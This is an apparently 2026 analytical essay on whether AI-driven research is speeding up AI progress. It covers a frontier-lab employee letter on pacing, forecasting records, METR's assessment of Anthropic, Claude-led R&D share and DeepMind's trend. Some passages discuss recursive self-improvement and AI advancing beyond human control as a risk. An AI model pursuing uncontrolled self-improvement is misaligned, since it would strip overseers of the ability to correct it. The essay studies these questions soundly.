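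In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted an unofficial copy of the list from that first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked elsewhere. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It stood at 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and later reached 1,386. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed.

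The 1,386 signatures are not forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The sentence about automation is only about what the companies believe, and according to the sentence about acceleration, nobody can say how large it will be. A researcher who gives an explosion a 5% chance still has good reason to sign, because even an unlikely disaster can justify precautions.

The signatories' comments differ widely, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI isn't sure that automated research is the right thing to control. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the present pace dangerous yet. By contrast, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, writes of "the coming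 intelligence explosion" as something to manage. None of the 70 people who had commented by the end of the first day gave a probability for an explosion.

Nicholas Joseph's comment is probably the most informative for this question. He leads pre-training at Anthropic, so he must know how language models work about as well as anyone. He says that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up the company's progress. He adds, "I'm not sure if or where it tops out". He is reporting feedback he has experienced directly, and he does not forecast how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

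Zvi Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He thinks the letter unmistakably shows that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. Some of the signers' comments support him. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. But the 70 commenters were 6% of those who had signed, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment.

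A bigger gap is that the views of the people who didn't sign are unknown. Mowshowitz quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together. The figures are rough, and the totals presumably include salespeople and lawyers. Even if every signatory expected an explosion, we would know only that at least 4% or so of the staff do.

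Someone might not have signed the statement because they expect no acceleration, or because they expect one and welcome it. Others may distrust governments, may never have seen the text, or may have wanted a stronger one. Nate Soares, for example, called it "softpedaling". The gap between Anthropic and Google is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic publicly supported the statement and its chief executive signed it, which made signing easy for its employees. The organisers addressed employees of frontier AI companies, so we can't infer what university researchers believe from their absence.

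### Interpretability researchers

Several of the best-known researchers who study the inside of trained models signed, including Chris Olah, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda said that AI is progressing very fast, that companies have incentives to go as fast as they can, and that coordinating a change of pace would need preparation. Those are reasons to want the option to slow down, and they don't depend on any particular forecast. Olah, Lindsey and Batson had left no public comment by the end of the first day.

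Leo Gao of OpenAI, who has worked on methods for finding recognisable concepts inside language models, wrote one of the most alarmed comments on the list. He described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and compared the critical point to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He did not say when he expects it or how likely he thinks it is.

These researchers' statements contain almost no predictions that anyone could score later. Their expertise may not help them much in forecasting the speed of an intelligence explosion, because they can't tell from looking inside a model how much harder the next improvement will be to find or how many chips the experiments will need.

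### Sutskever's two positions

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, seems at first to hold both views. He explained his doubts about current models to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and said that a second student who does very well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. The models are a more extreme case than the first student because developers train them on every programming problem they can find, so a high score is weak evidence of how they will handle anything else. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out".

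Sutskever helped create the methods he was criticising, and his pessimism about them is based on how they work. But he thinks somebody will find better ones. When Patel asked how long it would take to get a system that learns as well as a person and goes on to become superhuman, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years. He believes that people's ability to learn mathematics and programming, which evolution can't have prepared them for, points to some principle of learning that machines could also use.

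Sutskever's comments on feedback and speed gave some support to both sides. When Patel raised the idea of a million copies of Sutskever working on a server, Sutskever replied that returns would diminish, because research needs people who think differently. He also complained that the whole field had fixed on self-improving AI for lack of other ideas. But he doubted that testing a new idea takes the largest computers. He said the researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment, equivalent to about two of today's. If he is right, a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers less than many sceptics think, provided those researchers had ideas worth testing. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible once AI could learn on the job, but said its pace was hard to predict.

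Eight months later he signed "Pacing the Frontier". In his comment he wrote that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today", that measures to deal with it must be international, and that implementing them badly could make things worse. He gave no date and didn't say whether current methods will get there. In the interview he had already predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems. His signature is therefore consistent with what he believed in November, and we can't tell from it whether he has since changed his mind about language models.

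Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have also each founded a company to pursue an alternative to simply scaling up language models, and Sutskever's had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. If commercial incentives bias the forecasts of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, they could bias these three in the other direction.

### What selected cases can establish

The table sorts these statements by the three questions. A dash means that the statements described here contain no forecast on that point.

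| Person | Arrival | Feedback | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | At least a decade | – | Gradual |
| Chollet, 2017 and 2025 | About five years | Real, but bottlenecks limit it | No explosion |
| Karpathy, October 2025 and March 2026 | About a decade for capable agents | Every frontier laboratory will automate such experiments | Growth much as before |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | Diminishing returns from copies | Hard to predict |
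| Clark, May 2026 | At least 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | AI can push itself forward | Slower if AI stays uncreative |
| Pachocki, 2025 and later | Significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Will determine the pace within a few years | – |
| Joseph, July 2026 | – | Already raising the rate of progress | Unsure where it tops out |
| Amodei, September 2026 | – | Starting to happen | Drastically faster since the summer |
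| Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | About 20% for an explosion before 2029 | – |

The table can't show which way most experts lean, because the people in it are not a representative sample. Podcasters invite guests who are famous or have striking opinions, and a pre-training engineer with no interest in intelligence explosions will probably never appear in a table like this.

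A single counterexample can still refute a sweeping claim. Joseph and Pachocki contradict the claim that people who truly understand language models don't believe in rapid self-improvement, and Karpathy, who writes training code as a hobby, contradicts the claim that only outsiders doubt it. Deep technical knowledge is compatible with both views, and Sutskever's interview suggests that one person can hold a good part of each.

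The changes of mind are more suggestive. Karpathy and Chollet had both known for years how transformers work when they moved towards the optimists, at least on what AI can do and when. They changed their views because they saw newer models do things that older ones could not.

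## How accurate experts' forecasts of AI progress have been

Karpathy and Chollet changed their forecasts after newer models surprised them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered an explanation for such surprises in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), arguing that people who build AI judge its future by how hard the work feels with their current tools.

### Judging the future by present tools

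Yudkowsky listed three reasons, all about the present, that heads of AI laboratories gave for thinking AGI was decades away. They couldn't see how to build it with existing techniques, they knew how much work even modest results took, and they dealt every day with systems that made stupid mistakes. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes for something the whole research community can barely do to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week, and the most common answer was five. But an engineer at the frontier never notices the work getting easier, because nobody pays specialists to do what has become easy. The job therefore feels as hard two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.

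He gives historical examples of experts who underestimated progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, though, and experts also expect progress too early, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

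Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named putting away dishes without breaking any, and the other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50–60%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, which was still below the range the researcher had named but much closer to it.

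If working with difficult tools misleads people, those who train models should underestimate progress more than forecasters who have never trained one. Yudkowsky's essay also gives a reason to expect a few insiders to underestimate it less. He thought that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and that everyone else is further behind than they realise. Forecasts whose outcomes are now known can roughly test the first idea, but they are less useful for testing the second because few of the forecasters worked at the leading companies.

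### The 2022 tournament

In mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the four-month contest in which specialists and superforecasters failed to change each other's minds. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and by 2025 the institute could score 38 of them. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to AI achievements that later happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

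| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's explanation. Superforecasters are chosen for their record on general questions, so few of them can have been misled by the daily struggle of training models, yet their forecasts were less accurate than the experts'.

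The four results are not independent, however, because they all depended on language models improving quickly after 2022. A group that was somewhat more optimistic about that would have done better on all four. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may simply expect more progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field happens to move fast.

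Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters.

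An experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, on forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, offers slightly more evidence that technical knowledge helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but their forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Perhaps knowing how a result was obtained makes it easier to tell whether to expect another like it. But the crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, were about as accurate as Steinhardt's own technically informed predictions.

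### Programming problems and longer tasks

LEAP's experts also tended to underestimate progress. In the panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

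The institute noted that the problem set changes over time, so models might score lower on later versions. A reader objected that the score came from only 15 problems. When the institute asked its question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which the reader saw as adding only two to what AI could already do.

The objection is partly right. Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more in about one of every twenty attempts at the full set. The question also asks for the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The experts were clearly wrong on the question as the institute had worded it, but models did not make five years of progress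 in a few weeks.

Time horizons are measured on more tasks. In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, a stricter standard than the 50% used for METR's best-known figures. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

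This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. They had also revised their views of AI's impact more, so whatever made superforecasters slow to adjust in Steinhardt's experiment was not permanent. In both the first survey and the eighth, panellists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap in nine months.

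Both groups were nevertheless too cautious about the next few months. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The record had risen in 18 days by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

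A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year would have meant a doubling about every seven months. METR had measured a doubling about every four months since 2023, although at the 50% standard. The typical expert therefore seems to have expected a slowdown, and would have been more accurate by extending the trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat that method.

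### The Millennium Prize Problems

The clearest test of doubts based on how language models work against a definite result came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The typical expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Computer scientists, other experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers, so having a technical profession again made little difference.

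Panellists with low forecasts often argued that language models are fundamentally unable to do such work. Some thought it would take "entirely new architectures". One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all", since its novel results would be very easy for top mathematicians. Another doubted that reinforcement learning could take a model beyond human experts, because somebody has to create the problems and the rewards. Panellists with high forecasts replied that proofs can be checked and that current models would be good enough with tools such as Lean. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the problems.

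A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written in that language. Dozens of people compiled it over the following day. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirm in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accept it.

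A single success cannot refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, and the experts were wrong mainly about timing. If the chance had been the same every year, their forecast would have meant only about 6% in the first year, and most experts probably expected the chance to start lower and grow. Williams reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

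The arguments about architecture were less accurate than the numerical forecasts. Claude is a language model, so nobody needed an entirely new architecture, unless Anthropic has changed its design far more than outsiders know. The specialist who found the models uncreative reasoned much as Yudkowsky had described, inferring the limits of future models from those of a system in use that summer. But many people who had never trained a model gave the same low forecasts, so this habit is not limited to engineers.

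The prize's rules also affected the answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. Neither of the 2026 proofs can qualify before late 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will be scored as if AI had failed. On the question as worded, the experts' 10% was too high. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

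The question also requires five mathematicians to agree that the contribution probably could not have been made without AI. That condition might be hard to meet for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. The 60% figure for 2040 is a better guide to what experts believed about AI than the earlier figures, since a delay of a few years matters little over such a long period.

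Yudkowsky reacted to Alpöge's proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but suggests the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of argument in his 2017 essay. He thought no achievement would convince everyone that AGI was near, because people could always conclude that the task had been easier than they supposed.

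### Forecasters who expected human-level AI soon

The website AI Digest surveyed a very different group about AI progress in 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected human-level AI, as the AI Impacts survey defines it, by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

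| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

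Two of the forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, with no general tendency to underestimate. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. When they gave a range they were 80% sure of, it contained the true benchmark score 81% of the time on average.

The respondents forecast revenue and public opinion less accurately than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but revenue still grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people foresaw. The respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

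These forecasters had an easier task than LEAP's experts because they looked one year ahead instead of five. Some also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

A fairer comparison is between people who took the same survey. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Several staff of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind "AI 2027", did very well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though only staff who agreed to be identified are named. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI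 will progress in 2026*, Larsen and Kokotajlo's least accurate forecasts were on RE-Bench, the benchmark on the list that most resembles AI research, where they predicted more progress than occurred.

Epoch AI explains why similarly accurate forecasters can expect AGI at very different dates. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", differed by decades at the time on when AGI would arrive, but much of the gap came from disagreement about how much we can infer about AGI from a high benchmark score. Two people can therefore expect the same scores and disagree about nearly everything else.

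### Forecasts of acceleration itself

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters directly about faster AI progress. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, and five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine learning research.

METR defined the speed-up in terms of *effective compute*. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms also need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would make progress three times as fast. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

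The superforecasters and experts then supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%. The experts' small change is surprising for such a powerful system. Either they already expected it, or they thought that something other than research skill, perhaps a shortage of chips, would decide the pace. But they thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

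The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up.

There were so few participants that one or two different people could have changed the medians noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. A threefold speed-up could happen without an intelligence explosion. Effective compute includes extra chips, so a burst of investment could contribute to the speed-up without any feedback, although both groups thought a sharp acceleration in chips was unlikely. Feedback with an r below 1 could also triple the pace for two years before progress slowed again.

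### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Participants in METR's pilot thought that even superhuman scores on RE-Bench would be weak evidence about acceleration, partly because many already expected such scores by 2027. Epoch AI adds that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. An AI could therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to run a laboratory.

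A more basic difficulty is that a benchmark measures what a model can do on a given date, while an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The two invented engineers, one with an r of 2 and the other with an r of 0.8, could have predicted identical scores for every year up to now, because people did most of the research in those years and both engineers had the same past trend to extend. Their forecasts differ only after AI takes over the research, when the first expects progress to accelerate and the second expects it to slow down. Even a perfect record of forecasting FrontierMath scores therefore wouldn't show which of them is right.

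Surprising scores are some evidence about r. If a model does better than expected because researchers found better algorithms without extra effort, then research is more productive than people thought, and estimates of r should go up. If it does better because a company bought more chips, there is no reason to change estimates of r. A benchmark score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to do so.

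Short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term views on catastrophic risk deserve more trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The next large set of answers from that tournament is due in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by then that AGI exists. The answer will be another test of their forecasts of when AGI arrives.

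## Measurements of AI-driven research inside and outside the companies

Companies don't publish most of the figures that could show whether a model improved because of better algorithms, more chips or more help from AI. If specialists disagree about an intelligence explosion mainly because they see different data, outsiders who see the private figures should move towards the insiders' view. METR got such access in 2026, when Anthropic let it examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

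### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the scores were for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try these models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

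Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
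|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on the starting period, because if Anthropic happened to progress slowly before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up.

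Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the claim that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, though he calls the claim valid on the public data, which cover only released models. In this case, at least, insiders and outsiders could reach different conclusions simply because they had different data.

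Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed it. Anthropic explained that these details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the part of the case that METR considers strongest.

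### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now run far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

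In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Even an accurate measure of individual staff productivity would not show how fast the company is progressing. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that only about a fivefold gain would be needed, if the gain means that people do all their work that much faster. If progress rises with a fixed power of working speed, staff who work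 12 times as fast would make progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's. The same poll result is therefore compatible with almost the whole range that METR considers plausible.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, using the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much more research labour it requires. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If larger training runs and better algorithms used to contribute equally, and training runs are still growing at the same rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old path, this threefold speedup requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times,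 and perhaps ten by now, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

That calculation depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published three weeks after METR's assessment, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. After accounting for the extra experiments, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

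An optimist can argue that AI still deserves credit for the gains from the extra chips, because without AI there would have been too few ideas to test on them. That is a fair account of the past year, but it is less useful for forecasting what AI could do with a fixed set of chips, when the company can't buy more to clear a backlog of experiments.

### A doubled pace and a self-sustaining one

Suppose software used to double in quality every six months and now doubles every three. If later doublings also take three months, progress is twice as fast as before but no longer accelerating. On fixed hardware, doublings keep getting shorter only if r exceeds 1. If AI took over all the research at this point, the next two doublings would take 2.1 and 1.5 months with an r of 2, but 3.6 and 4.2 months with an r of 0.8. A measurement of the pace over a single year is compatible with either value of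 r.

Sustaining a doubled pace is harder than reaching it, however. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new speed. If research effort used to triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it would have to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and ordinary growth in chips supply a factor of three, so AI or additional chips would have to supply another factor of three every year. A lasting doubling would therefore be much stronger evidence of feedback than a brief one. AECI has been rising faster for only about a year, and factors other than AI probably played a large role at the beginning.

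Tom Davidson's work on r and computing bottlenecks supports the possibility of an explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he moves strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. He thinks the assessment shows that a moderate rise in capability can add a great deal of research labour. It is also evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because progress has already doubled without exhausting the computing power available for experiments. It does not rule out a later bottleneck, or a slowdown once researchers can no longer try ideas at ever larger scale.

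If Tadepalli is right, the argument about bottlenecks is weaker, because a laboratory that added experiments along with labour has not yet tested what labour can do alone. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details behind that finding, so the finding can't settle the matter for outsiders.

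### Work that Claude leads

Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic estimated in September that its language model, Claude, had led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated each category of the work. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

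Claude estimates its own share, which is an obvious weakness. A constant error would distort the level more than the trend, so the steep rise is probably more reliable than the 26%. But newer models may rate the same work differently. Anthropic could check this by having people and older models rate a sample.

Optimists expect the rise to continue. In one projection that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, and AI is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. A sceptic would expect the rise to level off, because companies give AI the easiest work first. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

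The share is also a limited measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude instantly did tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time, the rest of the work would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which the 26% leaves out.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

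Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

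This is the best evidence so far that automating most of the coding doesn't necessarily make AI improve faster. It fits the view that experiments or research judgement, rather than code, were always the main constraint. The company had no obvious commercial reason to understate its progress to investors, though it may have had a reason to understate it to reassure regulators.

In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been thinking of newer models or speaking loosely.

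The two statements can also both be true. If discoveries keep getting harder, progress would normally slow, and AI's help could be what has kept the trend steady. An optimist can read the steady trend as the last stage before acceleration, while a sceptic can read it as AI's help only just offsetting the growing difficulty. An outsider would need to know how fast Google DeepMind's staff and experimental computing power had grown, and whether that growth had slowed, to choose between these readings.

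### Unpublished papers as a test

Outside the companies, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tried in 2026 to measure how well AI agents do research that a computer can't grade. In their "shadow evaluations", agents receive the research question of an unpublished paper, so they can't have seen the answer in their training data. The paper's original authors then judge the agents' work, and in this study they rejected both attempts.

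This task is closer to a researcher's job than a benchmark with an answer key, because an agent has to decide what would count as a good answer and when it has found one. The two failures support the sceptical view that good scores on well-specified tasks can exaggerate what AI can do in research. But a system that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time, so two failures can rule out only a very high success rate.

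The judges may also favour approaches like their own. Giving doctoral students the same questions, and not telling the judges which papers came from AI, would show how demanding the standard was. And the test requires a complete piece of research, whereas the help that METR's interviewees described was mostly AI carrying out people's ideas, so agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still make the people using them much faster.

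### Records that would help

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. They object that benchmarks focus on software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. Their alternatives include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and what share of its research budget goes to capital rather than people. They also suggest randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, although staff who rely on AI may refuse to give it up.

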